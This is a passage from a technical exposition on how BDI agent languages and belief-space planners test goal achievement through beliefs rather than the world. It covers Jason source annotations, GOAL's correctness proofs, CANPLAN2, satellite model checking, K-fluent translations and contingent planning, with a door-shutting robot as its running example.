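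In the last case, the caretaker's software agent sends the robot a "tell" message with the content `shut` while the robot is driving. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool trace a similar message about a left-hand door. The robot adds `shut` to its belief base, with a note of who sent it, and this raises an event just as a percept would. In the formal semantics, plan C can respond in the same cycle, and the robot turns back without having reached the door.

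Vieira and colleagues define "tell" as a message whose sender, *s*, intends the receiver to believe "(that *s* believes)" the content. The robot stores `shut` with the caretaker's name attached. Any plan that checks only for `shut` ignores that name and treats the caretaker's opinion as a fact about the door.

The robot can refuse messages through a function called `SocAcc`, for "social acceptance", which decides which ones it will process. Williams, in *The Jason Interpreter*, compares the function to a spam filter and notes that programmers usually supply their own version. It can exclude senders the robot has no reason to trust, but a message from an honest caretaker who is thinking of a different door would still get through.

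### Asking where a belief came from

All four runs end with the same report, but the stored beliefs differ slightly. Every belief in Jason has an annotation naming its source. According to Jason's documentation, `source(percept)` marks a belief that came from sensing, `source(self)` marks a mental note, and `source(caretaker)` marks a belief sent by an agent called caretaker. JaKtA, a newer BDI language written for Kotlin and modelled on Jason, also distinguishes self from percept.

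A programmer can make a plan depend on these labels. A question matches a stored belief only if the belief has all the annotations in the question. The question `shut` has no annotations, so it matches `shut` from any source, which is why all four beliefs ended the goal. The question `shut[source(percept)]` matches only a belief that came at least partly from sensing. Vieira and colleagues describe a plan that should run only if the agent itself has seen someone drowning. The plan can run on a belief labelled with both "percept" and "passerby", but not on one labelled only "passerby".

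The labels also determine what new percepts can overwrite. The default update deletes only beliefs that came from perception and are no longer perceived. A comment in the code, archived by SourceForge (2013), describes this step as going through "percepts in the BB that is not perceived anymore", where BB is the belief base. Williams describes the update more broadly, as adding each percept that is not yet in the belief base and removing each belief that is no longer among the percepts. Taken literally, that would delete every mental note and every message once per cycle.

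A false percept therefore disappears once the switch comes unstuck, but a false mental note stays until some plan deletes it, even if a percept directly contradicts it. Jason has a second kind of negation, written `~`, for things the agent believes to be false, so a better sensor could deliver `~shut` as a percept. The robot would then hold both `shut`, from its own mental note, and `~shut`, from the sensor, and a query for `shut` would still succeed. Jason doesn't check beliefs for consistency, and its developers leave it to programmers to add such checks.

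The same limit affects the 2006 maintenance pattern. Jason's reference page *Class Agent* states that a belief added without a source gets the label `source(self)`. If that applies to the assumption at the start of the pattern, the assumption is a mental note, and the agent won't remove it when it first perceives its surroundings. The museum robot avoids the problem because Hübner and colleagues gave it a plan that deletes `battery_charged` whenever the perceived charge falls below 20%.

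To make the door robot rely on its own sensing, the programmer has to change three lines:

```
A  +!shut : shut[source(percept)] <- true.
B  +!shut : true <- go(door); push; back_away; ?shut[source(percept)].
C  +shut[source(percept)] : true <- .succeed_goal(shut).
```

All three lines need the label. If plan C kept its old form, the caretaker's message would still end the goal mid-corridor, even if the other two lines required the label. The directive that generates the pattern does not help, since the documentation shows it producing tests for plain *g*, without the label.

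| How the belief arrives | What the robot stores | Does it end the goal under the plain test? | Does it end the goal under the percept-only test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good percept | `shut[source(percept)]` | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty percept | `shut[source(percept)]` | Yes | Yes |
| Mental note | `shut[source(self)]` | Yes | No |
| "Tell" message | `shut[source(caretaker)]` | Yes | No |

The narrower test rules out the mental note and the message, but not the faulty percept. The label records only the channel through which a belief came, so when a jammed switch produces the percept, the robot stores the same belief, with the same label, as when the door is shut.

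The narrower test also rejects some true beliefs. If the sensor's battery is flat, the caretaker's message may be the only way for the robot to learn that the door is shut, and it would keep pushing under the narrower test. The test also rejects conclusions drawn from percepts. For example, one of the museum robot's plans adds `battery_charged` when the perceived battery level reaches 100%, which makes that belief a mental note. If the robot's charging goal required `battery_charged[source(percept)]`, the goal could never succeed, so the programmer would have to test the battery level itself.

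The label `source(percept)` also doesn't prove that anything was sensed. *Class Agent* adds `source(self)` only to a belief that has no source, so a programmer can write `source(percept)` on a belief by hand. The next percept update should delete that belief, because no current percept matches it, but by then its addition has raised the event `+shut[source(percept)]`, and plan C can respond to it.

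A label alone does not guard against the jammed switch. One option is to change how percepts update beliefs. Replying to a user on Jason's mailing list, Hübner (2024) explained that programmers who want to do this must customise the function that reads percepts. A customised function could, for instance, ignore "pressed" until the reading has lasted for a minute. To keep a number with a percept, he also suggested having a plan copy the number into an annotation on a new belief. The annotation could hold a degree of confidence in the reading.

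Alternatively, the programmer can require two sources. Vieira and colleagues show how a plan can require that two independent witnesses have reported the same thing, and `shut[source(percept), source(caretaker)]` does this for the door. A jammed switch then can't end the goal unless the caretaker is also mistaken. But if the robot shuts the door after the caretaker has gone home, it has no way to finish.

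## Languages that store goals explicitly, and what their correctness proofs show

An AgentSpeak agent stores events and partly completed plans but no list of the states it wants to bring about, so a programmer who wants it to check whether it believes a goal has been reached has to write that check into the plans. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced GOAL, a language that keeps such a list and deletes a goal once the agent believes it has been achieved. The paper also provides a logic for proving that a GOAL program reaches its goals. These proofs show what the agent will come to believe, and further assumptions are needed to prove that the goals are achieved in the world.

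### Beliefs and goals in GOAL

A GOAL agent's mental state is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩. Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base, a set of formulas that describe states the agent wants to reach. Σ must be consistent, and every goal γ in Γ must meet three conditions:

- γ does not follow from the beliefs (Σ ⊭ γ).
- γ is not a contradiction.
- Every logical consequence of γ that meets the first two conditions is also in Γ.

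The first condition yields the axiom Bφ → ¬Gφ, which means that if the agent believes φ, then φ is not one of its goals. This is a weaker requirement than Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, under which a robot with the goal of shutting a door must believe that the door is open. A GOAL robot can have that goal without any belief about whether the door is open.

Goals don't have to be consistent with one another. An agent may want to be at home and also at the movies, since it could do one after the other. The logic therefore never merges two goals into one.

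It does split up joint goals. Suppose someone orders the door robot to shut the door and switch off a lamp. Its goal is `shut ∧ lamp_off`, and by the third condition it also has each half as a goal. When the robot comes to believe that the door is shut, `shut` leaves the goal base, but the joint goal stays until the robot believes both halves. If the robot then stops believing that the door is shut, `shut` becomes a goal again. De Boer and colleagues compare this to a maintenance goal. This gives some protection against a jammed door switch. If someone frees the switch while the lamp is still on, the robot goes back to the door. If the robot has already switched off the lamp, the joint goal is gone and the robot does nothing.

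### Actions as changes of belief

The rest of a GOAL program is a set of rules of the form φ → do(*a*), meaning that the agent may do *a* when φ holds of its beliefs and goals. The programmer specifies each basic action by a function T, where T(*a*, Σ) is the belief base that results from doing *a* when the beliefs were Σ. The language then works out the effect on the whole mental state:

M(*a*, ⟨Σ, Γ⟩) = ⟨T(*a*, Σ), Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(*a*, Σ) ⊨ ψ}⟩

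The agent updates its beliefs and then deletes every goal that follows from the updated beliefs. Blind commitment is therefore part of the meaning of every basic action. The formula only deletes goals, so it would need an extra step to bring back `shut` in the lamp example, as the third condition requires. A programmer can override blind commitment with drop(φ), which removes every goal that entails φ. The action adopt(φ) adds a goal, but the agent can't perform it if it already believes φ.

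Suppose the robot believes `at_door` and has the goal `shut`, and the programmer has specified that pushing adds `shut` to its beliefs. After a push, the robot believes `at_door` and `shut`, and no longer has the goal. GOAL also allows an action ins(φ), which inserts φ into the belief base. Performing ins(`shut`) instead of pushing leaves the robot in exactly the same mental state. The two actions therefore have the same effect in the formal semantics here, although pushing moves a door and ins(`shut`) changes only the belief base.

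The semantics contains no world in which they could differ. A run of a program is an endless sequence of mental states and rules, and each state is either the result of the agent's last action or identical to the state before it, so a draught or a caretaker cannot change anything. A programmer could treat sensing as part of an action by choosing a T whose result describes what the robot would see afterwards. But T is a function, so a push has exactly one result for any given belief base, and allowing for the carpet would require two.

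### The shopping agent

The worked example is an agent that buys books on the web for its user. It starts on the user's home page with the goal of having bought Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Its four rules apply only to books that the agent still has the goal of buying.

| What the agent believes | What it may do | What it believes afterwards |
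|---|---|---|
| It is on the home page or the cart page | Go to the shop | It is on the shop's main page |
| It is on the main page and the book is not in the cart | Search for the book | It is on the book's page |
| It is on the book's page | Put the book in the cart | The book is in the cart and it is on the cart page |
| The book is in the cart | Pay (possible only if it believes it is on the cart page) | It has bought the book and is on the main page |

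The programmer writes the last column as Hoare triples. A triple {φ} *a* {ψ} means that if φ holds before the agent attempts *a*, then ψ holds afterwards. The programmer also has to list what each action leaves unchanged. For instance, no action makes the agent stop believing that it has bought a book. These statements are all about beliefs, and the logic supplies the effect on goals through the rule {Gφ} *a* {Bφ ∨ Gφ}. Under this rule, an agent that has φ as a goal will either believe φ or still have φ as a goal after any action except a drop.

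With *D* and *P* for the two books, the property to prove is:

initial beliefs ∧ G(bought(*D*) ∧ bought(*P*)) ↦ B(bought(*D*) ∧ bought(*P*))

The arrow ↦ means "leads to". De Boer and colleagues describe the result as "buying (or believing to have bought) these books", but the formula supports only the version in brackets.

The proof is a chain of seven steps, each of the form "φ ensures ψ". A step holds if every rule of the program, tried while φ is true and ψ is false, either keeps φ true or makes ψ true, and at least one rule makes ψ true. The semantics assumes that the agent keeps trying every rule, so ψ must eventually become true. The chain runs from the home page to the shop, to one book's page, to the cart, and back to the main page with that book either bought or still in the cart. It then runs to the second book's page, to the cart again, and finally to the agent's belief that it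 has bought both books.

As printed, the program doesn't have this property, because the last step fails. On the cart page, the first rule allows the agent to return to the main page instead of paying. If it does so with the last book in the cart, it gets stuck, because it can't search for a book that is already in the cart and can pay only on the cart page. Every rule still gets its turn, but none has any effect. Deleting "or the cart page" from the first rule fixes the program, since paying takes the agent back to the main page anyway. The error is entirely in the agent's own rules and beliefs, which the logic covers, and a computer check of all seven steps would have caught it.

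### From believed purchases to bought books

The repaired proof shows that the agent actually buys the books only if we assume that whenever the agent pays for a book it believes is in its cart, the shop sells it that book. This requires that the agent is on the cart page when it believes it is, that the right book is in the cart, and that the shop accepts the payment. If the shop declines the card on the last purchase, the agent still records both books as bought and drops its goal. Like Cohen and Levesque's competence, the assumption only has to hold from belief to fact.

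A more careful agent would wait for the shop's confirmation before recording a purchase. Paying would then have two possible outcomes, which T cannot express, and the proof would also need a new assumption that a confirmation eventually arrives.

A much shorter program shows how little the property requires to happen at the shop. Suppose the agent has only the rule G(bought(*D*) ∧ bought(*P*)) → do(ins(bought(*D*) ∧ bought(*P*))). This program satisfies the same correctness property, with a proof of one step instead of seven, and never opens a web page. No user would accept it, but the property doesn't rule it out, because it mentions only the agent's goals and beliefs.

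### CAN, CANPLAN and goals reached by luck

Other languages keep the programmer's plan and attach the belief test to it. In the language CAN, the construct Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) of Winikoff and colleagues combines a success condition, a program and a failure condition. A successor, CANPLAN, added planning ahead. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), Sardina and Padgham pointed out that agents in both languages could keep pursuing a goal that had already been achieved. In both languages, only the agent's plans could change its beliefs, so sensor input could not update the belief base directly.

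Their revised language, CANPLAN2, has a three-stage cycle. The agent first advances one intention by one step. It then takes in all pending external events, including sensor reports that add or delete a belief. Finally, it goes through its intentions and ends every active goal whose success or failure condition follows from its beliefs. If a draught slams the door while the door robot is busy with another intention, the robot takes in the report in the second stage and ends the goal in the third.

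Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no active goal that it believes achieved or failed, it has none at the end of any later cycle. They summarize this by saying that the agent "will never desire goals that are currently true", but the theorem covers only goals that the agent *believes* are true. If the sensor's battery were flat, the door robot would go on pursuing a goal that is currently true, and the theorem would still hold.

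The order of the stages matters because actions in CANPLAN2 also change beliefs directly, and each action has a fixed list of effects. If the list for `push` includes `shut`, the robot believes the door is shut as soon as it has pushed, even if the carpet has stopped the door. A sensor report in the same cycle deletes that belief before the robot checks its goals, so the robot keeps trying. If the report comes a cycle later, the robot has already dropped the goal.

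CANPLAN2 can remedy that case too, because a programmer can write rules that make the agent adopt a goal whenever it holds a certain belief. In the published example, a cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room when it believes that the room is dirty and that it isn't busy. A similar rule for open doors would send the door robot back after a false success, once it received a correct reading.

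Unlike GOAL in its 2002 form, CANPLAN2 has a formal environment, a function that takes the sequence of actions performed so far and returns a set of events. The only restriction on its sensor reports is that it never reports a statement as both true and false at the same time. The formal model has no separate facts about the world, such as whether a door is actually open, so within it a sensor report can't be wrong.

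A CANPLAN2 agent also gives up subgoals more readily. Sardina and Padgham describe a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds the soda sold out but bottled water available. An AgentSpeak agent might abandon the whole goal of quenching its thirst, and a CAN agent might wait indefinitely for more soda. A CANPLAN2 agent buys the water instead, but only once it has no usable plan left for getting soda. It does not need to believe that it has soda or that soda is impossible to get. Sardina and Padgham concede that an agent may overcommit to a subgoal if some plan always looks usable and none ever works.

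The construct Plan(*P*) makes the agent search for a complete way through *P* before it takes the first step. The search starts from the current belief base and applies the listed effects of one action after another until the program is finished. It relies entirely on these belief updates, because no sensor reports arrive while it runs. In the door robot's case, the search finds that driving, pushing and backing away ends with `shut` in the belief base, because the programmer listed `shut` as an effect of pushing. If the plan library also held a plan for the same goal that consisted only of the mental note `+shut`, the search would also accept that plan. The programmer would have to supply such a shortcut, though, because the search can combine only the plans it has been given.

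### Checking a satellite's decisions

Proofs done by hand can contain small errors, as the shopping agent example shows. Dennis and colleagues instead ran a model checker on the actual agent program. Besides the search robot, they applied it to software for satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is visible to a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to make many decisions on its own.

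Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines. If a line ruptured, the pressure dropped and the agent could switch to the other line. A separate component, the abstraction engine, turned readings such as "fuel pressure is 65.3" into statements such as "the thruster is broken" and added these to the agent's beliefs, so the agent never handled the pressure readings.

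To check the agent, Dennis and colleagues removed the physical satellite and the control software altogether. From the code of the abstraction engine they read off which beliefs it could produce. Each time the agent acted, the checker tried every combination of those beliefs that they had allowed for the run. In the simplest case, with no thruster failures, they proved:

PlanningSucceeds(middle) ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds(middle) ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)

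If the satellite's agent receives a flight plan whenever it asks for one, and if carrying out a plan always leads it to believe that it has arrived, then it will eventually believe that it is holding its position in the middle of the line. The second premise also concerns only the agent's beliefs, so the theorem would still hold if the satellite were drifting away the whole time. The check covered 33 states and took ten seconds.

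When they allowed for broken thrusters, they proved that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The proof used 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes.

Model checking also exposed cases that the plans didn't cover, such as a thruster that broke again after the agent had repaired it. The team had missed these cases when testing the software on a physical test rig and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures. They then added plans for them. A missing plan is a defect whether or not the sensors work, and a proof about beliefs is well suited to finding it.

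In a formation, one agent's belief can depend on another's. A lead agent assigned the positions, and the followers messaged it when they were in place. The checker verified that a follower sends this message only if it believes it is in its assigned position, and that if all the followers respond, the leader eventually believes that the line has formed. A single follower that is wrong about its position can therefore make the leader wrongly believe that the line has formed, even if every agent behaves as verified.

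### What a proof about beliefs is worth

Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". A satellite operator wants the satellite to be in position, and may feel that a proof about what it believes misses the point. Dennis and colleagues defend their choice on two grounds.

The first is that an agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so people will want to know whether it would make the same decisions as a human with the same information. We don't usually call a pilot's decision bad because of a false instrument reading that the pilot couldn't detect. On this view, it is most important to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

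The other is that nobody can verify the real world exhaustively. A proof that a satellite *will* reach its position has to rely on a model of thrusters, orbits and sensors, and the assumptions in such a model are often buried in its code, where even the people who wrote it may overlook them. A proof about beliefs leaves these assumptions out, so anyone who wants a conclusion about the world has to add them explicitly. For the satellite, the assumption to add is B maintaining(middle) ⇒ in_position(middle), which means that if the agent believes it is in the middle, it is.

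The second argument is strongest when others have proved what the agent's proof leaves out. Other researchers had already proved that cars do not collide if they keep a certain distance, calculated from their speeds and braking power. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent and verified that it accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. We can draw conclusions about collisions from the two results together, provided that the agent believes the distance is safe only when the formula holds for the real cars.

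For safety properties, Dennis and colleagues propose to replace □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, which they explain as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens. The formula is stronger than that, since it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent without sensors might have no belief either way, and would then satisfy the explanation but not the formula.

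The reply works less well for a test of success. An agent's beliefs are the right basis for judging whether it chose sensibly, but a conclusion that the job is done depends almost entirely on the added line about the sensors, which the proof does not help establish. Trying every combination of percepts doesn't establish it either, because that shows only how the agent reacts to a reading, not how often the reading is true. The combinations do include some that only faulty sensors would produce, and the cruise-control agent behaved as required even when its input indicated that the driver was braking and accelerating at once.

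Later work in the same line also assumes that all incoming reports are correct. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) outlines an agent that monitors its actions for deterioration by comparing what it perceives after an action with what the action should have achieved. After repeated failures, it replaces the action and checks the new plan. The paper's example is a Mars rover with a faulty ability to move. The design allows for a wrong description of what an action does, but if the rover's position sensor failed instead of its wheels, the agent could replace a way of driving that still worked.

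Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee correct sensor data, so they would like to prove probabilistic statements. For example, if sensor data and actions are both 98% reliable, then in 97% of cases the agent will never come to believe that it is in a bad state. They had begun to connect their checker to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Such a theorem would still be about the agent's beliefs, and finding how often those beliefs are right would take a further calculation.

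When a robot judges success by its beliefs, its chance of wrongly dropping a goal can be much higher than the sensor's error rate, because a single false reading is enough to end the goal. Suppose the door is open and each reading independently has a 2% chance of being a false "pressed". The chance that the robot has wrongly dropped its goal is 51% after 35 readings and 87% after 100. If the robot required two such readings in a row, the chance over 100 readings would fall to about 4%. A jammed switch breaks the assumption of independence. One false reading makes the next almost certain, so requiring a second reading from the same switch adds hardly any protection.

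## Planning over sets of possible states

The agents described so far mostly follow plans that a programmer wrote in advance. A planner is a program that works out its own plan from a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal. The simplest kind, a classical planner, needs a complete description of the starting situation. When that isn't available, a planner can keep a set of all the situations that might be the real one and treat the goal as reached only when it holds in all of them. This is still a test of belief, but there is a short proof that, under explicit conditions, an agent using it never stops before the goal is reached.

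### How actions and observations change the set

Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, give the definitions that much later work uses. A world state settles every fact in the model, such as whether the door is shut. A belief state *b* is the set of world states that the agent considers possible. (Some planners also give each state a probability.) Let F(*a*, *s*) be the set of states that action *a* might lead to from state *s*. After the agent does *a*, its belief state is:

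*b*ₐ = {*s* : *s* ∈ F(*a*, *s*′) for some *s*′ ∈ *b*}

The planner applies the action *a* to each state in *b*, the set of possible states, and collects the results. The agent may do *a* only if *a* is possible in every state in *b*.

An observation then removes states from the set. Let o(*a*, *s*) be the reading that the sensor gives after *a* if the resulting state is *s*. When the agent receives the reading *o*, it keeps only the states that fit:

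*b*ₐᵒ = {*s* ∈ *b*ₐ : o(*a*, *s*) = *o*}

Before the reading arrives, the planner can only divide *b*ₐ into groups, one for each reading that might come.

A set of states can express things that some of the earlier designs could not. F can list two results for a push, one with the door shut and one with the door stopped by the carpet, whereas GOAL's function T allowed only one. A belief state can also record that the door is shut or the switch has jammed, by containing only states in which at least one of the two is true.

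### The door with and without a look

Suppose the door robot is standing at the door and does not know whether it is open or shut. Its belief state is {open, shut}. A push shuts an open door and leaves a shut door as it is:

{open, shut} → push → {shut}

One push ensures that the door is open, though the robot never learns whether it was open to begin with. This push is a conformant plan, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible initial state without sensing.

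A standard example has more steps. In the version used in *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* (Bryce, Kambhampati and Smith, 2006), one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. Dunking also clogs the toilet, so the agent must flush before dunking again. The conformant plan is to dunk the first package, flush, and dunk the second. After the first dunk, the bomb is disarmed in one possible state and armed in the other. After the second, it is disarmed in both, though the agent still doesn't know which package contained the bomb.

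Now suppose the door is too heavy to push but has a button that shuts it when it is open and opens it when it is shut:

{open, shut} → press → {shut, open} → press → {open, shut}

However often the robot presses the button, both states remain possible, so there is no conformant plan. If the robot can also look at the door, it can do better:

{open, shut} → look → {open} or {shut}

{open} → press → {shut}

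The plan is to look, press the button if the door is open, and otherwise stop. This is a contingent plan, a tree that branches wherever the agent makes an observation. (A goal of finding out whether the door is shut would already be met after the look, on either branch.)

Albore, Palacios and Geffner, in *A Translation-based Approach to Contingent Planning*, count such a tree as a solution if the agent can carry out every branch and each one ends in a belief state where the goal is true. Brafman and Shani (2012), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, require that following the tree from every possible initial state leads to a world state where the goal is true, without mentioning belief. For a finite tree the two definitions agree, because the belief state at the end of a branch contains exactly the world states in which that branch could end. So if a finite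 plan reaches the goal from every possible initial state, the agent also knows at the end that the goal is true.

### Why the final belief is true

Assume that the real initial state is in the initial set, and that the model describes the actions and sensors correctly. Then the real state stays in the belief state throughout:

- At the start, the real state *w* is in *b* by assumption.
- When the agent does *a*, the world moves to some state in F(*a*, *w*). Since *w* was in the old belief state, the new one includes all of F(*a*, *w*).
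- When a reading arrives, the agent deletes only the states that would have given a different reading. The real state gave this one, so it remains.

If the final set contains the real state and the goal holds in every state of the set, the goal holds in the real state. Cohen and Levesque had to assume that an agent is competent, meaning that when it believes its goal holds, it is right. Here competence follows from assumptions about the starting set, the actions and the sensors, which an engineer can examine separately.

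### How the guarantee fails

Each assumption can be false, and each failure can leave the robot believing that an open door is shut:

| What the model gets wrong | What the planner computes | What happens to the door |
|---|---|---|
| A missing initial state: someone has wedged the door open | {open, shut} → push → {shut} | It stays wedged open |
| A missing effect: a door can rebound after a hard push | {open} → push → {shut} | It swings shut and opens again |
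| A wrong observation: the switch has jammed, and the robot looks by reading it | {open, shut} → look → {shut} | It stays open |

If a caretaker can open the door without the robot observing it and the model leaves this out, that also counts as a missing effect, because the model must include everything that can change the world. Once the set of possible states no longer contains the real state, observations cannot restore it, since they only remove states. A later action can make the set contain the real state again by chance, for instance if a second push really does shut the door.

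A designer who foresees one of these failures can put it into the model. If the model includes the wedge, a push leads to {shut, wedged open}, and the robot has to look before it can stop. If it includes the rebound, a push leads to {shut, open}. To allow for the jammed switch, the designer can record in each world state whether the switch works. The reading "pressed" then doesn't rule out an open door with a jammed switch, so the robot can't conclude from this sensor alone that the door is shut. These repairs prevent false success, but they leave the robot with more possibilities to exclude, and it may no longer be able to recognise a real success.

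If the designer did not foresee the failure, a later reading may contradict every state in the set. Suppose the robot's belief state is {shut} and a camera shows an open door. The robot deletes its only remaining state. Every statement holds in all members of an empty set, so a program that only checked whether the goal holds in every remaining state would report success. Brafman and Shani's published main loop runs until the goal holds in all states of the current set, so taken literally it would stop here. They rule this case out by assuming that observations are accurate. Palacios and Geffner (2009) exclude it in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* by defining belief states as non-empty.

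In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues allow an agent to recover in some cases when new information contradicts its beliefs. They point out that the real initial situation may not be among those the agent considers possible, and that an agent in the theory they build on can't consistently accept information that contradicts its beliefs. In their version, the agent ranks the possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones. A robot could include the wedged door as an unlikely possibility. After a push it would believe the door was shut, but if the camera then showed it open, the robot would believe the door was wedged instead.

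However, the proof above doesn't apply to beliefs of this kind. The robot can falsely believe that the door is shut even when the real state is the wedged one and the set has always included it. An agent that stops as soon as it holds such a belief can stop too early, and it may never make the observation that would correct the belief.

### Reaching the goal without knowing it

Even with a perfect model, the proof rules out only false success. The agent can still reach its goal without knowing it. Brafman and Shani give an example in which the goal is a single fact *p*, which the agent can't observe and whose initial value it doesn't know. The agent's only action, flip, reverses the value of *p*. The agent can get from any world state to one where *p* is true, but it can never get to a belief state where *p* is true in every state it considers possible.

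The door with the button is the same problem if the robot can't look. The door is certain to be shut either before the first press or just after it. The robot can work out that its goal is met at one of those two moments, but not which one, so it can't know when to stop.

In planning, a dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach the goal. Brafman and Shani call a belief state a belief dead-end if the agent can't get from it to a belief state in which the goal is true in every possible state. In the flip problem, every belief state the agent can reach is a belief dead-end, although no world state is a dead end. A planner that uses the set test will correctly report that the problem has no solution, even if the door happens to be shut.

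### K-fluents

Listing sets of states quickly becomes impractical, because *n* yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ possible states. Another method is to use ordinary planning variables to describe what the agent knows, then give the problem to a classical planner. A fluent is a fact that can change. For each fluent *p*, a translation introduces two K-fluents. K*p* means that the agent knows *p* to be true, and K¬*p* means that it knows *p* to be false. If neither holds, the agent doesn't know whether *p* is true. The goal "the door is shut" becomes K*shut*, and an action that required *p* requires K*p*.

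The effects of actions need two rules each. Suppose that a push shuts the door if the carpet is flat. In the basic translation that Palacios and Geffner call K₀, this becomes:

- A support rule, K*flat* → K*shut*: if the robot knows that the carpet is flat, then after the push it knows that the door is shut.
- A cancellation rule, ¬K¬*flat* → ¬K¬*shut*: unless the robot knows that the carpet is not flat, then after the push it no longer knows that the door is open.

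Without the second rule, a robot unsure about the carpet could push the door and still count as knowing that it was open.

Palacios and Geffner prove that K₀ is sound, so any plan that makes K*p* true also makes *p* true from every possible initial state. But K₀ misses some plans that work because it can't reason by cases. For example, a programmer might describe pushing as "if the door is open, it becomes shut". A robot that starts with {open, shut} doesn't know that the door is open, so K₀ doesn't find the one-push plan. K₀ does find it if the programmer writes that a push always results in a shut door, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

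The fuller translation adds tags, which are assumptions about the initial state. K*p*/*t* means that the agent knows *p* to be true now if *t* was true at the start. When K*p*/*t* holds for every tag in a set that covers all the possibilities, a "merge" action lets the planner conclude K*p*. For the bomb, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | If the bomb was in package 1 | If the bomb was in package 2 | What the agent knows without assumptions |
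|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Armed | Armed | Armed |
| Dunk package 1 | Disarmed | Armed | Neither |
| Flush | Disarmed | Armed | Neither |
| Dunk package 2 and merge | Disarmed | Disarmed | Disarmed |

The translation finds every conformant plan if it uses one tag for each possible initial state, but the number of tags can then grow exponentially with the number of unknown facts. Palacios and Geffner show that a much smaller set of tags is enough for most standard test problems.

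### When the planner picks its own observation

Sensing causes a further difficulty because a classical planner can't handle an action with two possible results. Albore and colleagues translate looking at the door as such an action, which results in either K*shut* or K¬*shut*. In *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, Bonet and Geffner replaced each sensor with two ordinary actions, which they call assumptions. For the door, one has the effect K*shut* and the other K¬*shut*. This translation is optimistic because the planner can assume whichever observation suits its plan.

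For a robot that starts with {open, shut} and has the goal K*shut*, the shortest plan is to look at the door and find it shut. In the planner's calculation, this reaches the goal without anyone touching the door. If the robot executed the assumption that the door will be found shut as though it were a real action, and recorded K*shut*, it would wrongly stop whenever the door was open.

Bonet and Geffner avoid this by letting the robot follow the plan only until the first point where a sensor will test an assumption. The real reading then determines what the robot knows. If the reading is "open", the plan has no branch for it, so the planner has to make a new plan from the robot's current knowledge, starting with the button. The robot stops only when the K-fluents produced by real readings and actions satisfy the goal.

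Brafman and Shani's planner, SDR, removes the bias towards favourable sensor readings. It picks one possible initial state arbitrarily and assumes the sensors will give the readings that state would produce. The plan must still lead to a belief state in which the goal holds in every possible state. If SDR picks "open", it plans to look and then press the button. If the door is actually shut, the robot sees this when it looks and has nothing left to do.

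In the idealised version of SDR, which keeps the complete set, every failed plan rules out at least the initial state that SDR had picked. The number of new plans therefore can't exceed the number of initial states. Brafman and Shani use this limit to prove that the agent will reach its goal after finitely many steps, provided it can never enter a belief dead-end.

The optimistic approach can handle problems with too many possible states to list. Bonet and Geffner's planner solved 462 of 545 test problems, including one that involved finding and delivering 18 balls of unknown colour and position, with more than 10⁴⁵ possible initial states. But Bonet and Geffner warn that planning under optimism isn't always good, particularly when the agent can't back up. For example, a robot that wrongly assumed there was a charger in the next room might let a self-locking door close behind it before discovering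 its mistake.

Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) still use this method in *Seeing is Believing*. They combine K-fluents and optimistic planning with a vision-language model that supplies the observations, and in their planning model they again assume that the observations are exactly correct.

### Plans with no fixed length

The examples so far need only a few steps. *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2006) shows that a common way of judging plans by their belief states fails for tasks that may take any number of steps. Under strict uncertainty, the agent knows what is possible but has no probabilities.

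Sardina and colleagues criticise a definition under which a plan works from a belief state in either of two cases. If the plan tells the agent to stop, the goal must hold in that belief state. If it calls for an action, the rest of the plan must work from every belief state the action might lead to. A plan is adequate if it works from the initial belief state. Sardina and colleagues prove that every adequate plan has an upper limit on the number of actions it can take.

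The proof uses the tree of everything that might happen when the agent follows the plan. Each action leads to only finitely many belief states, so by König's lemma, the tree would contain an infinite branch if its depth had no limit. The agent would never stop on that branch, so the plan would not be adequate.

Their example is an agent that has to cut down a tree. It knows that the tree will fall after some finite number of chops, but not how many. The obvious plan is to chop, look, and repeat until the tree is down. The belief state is a set of numbers, one for each number of chops that may still be needed:

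| Point in the plan | Chops that may still be needed |
|---|---|
| Start: the tree is up | 1, 2, 3, … |
| After a chop | 0, 1, 2, … |
| After a look that shows the tree down | 0 |
| After a look that shows the tree still up | 1, 2, 3, … |

After an unsuccessful chop, the agent is back in its initial belief state. The plan has no limit on its length, so by the theorem it isn't adequate. Yet it works for every possible tree. If the tree needs seven chops, the agent looks seven times and stops.

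The definition goes wrong because it allows each new reading to come from any state in the current belief state. It therefore includes an infinite branch on which every reading shows the tree still standing. No tree in the model could produce those readings, since every tree falls after a finite number of chops.

Sardina and colleagues repair the definition by following the plan from each possible initial world separately, using the readings that world would produce. Each run must end with the agent stopping in a belief state where the goal holds in every world it considers possible. They call such a plan adequate′. The chopping plan is adequate′ because its run is finite however many chops the tree needs. The two definitions always agree on plans with a fixed limit on their length. If the agent knew that no tree needs more than a thousand chops, the chopping plan would be adequate in both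 senses.

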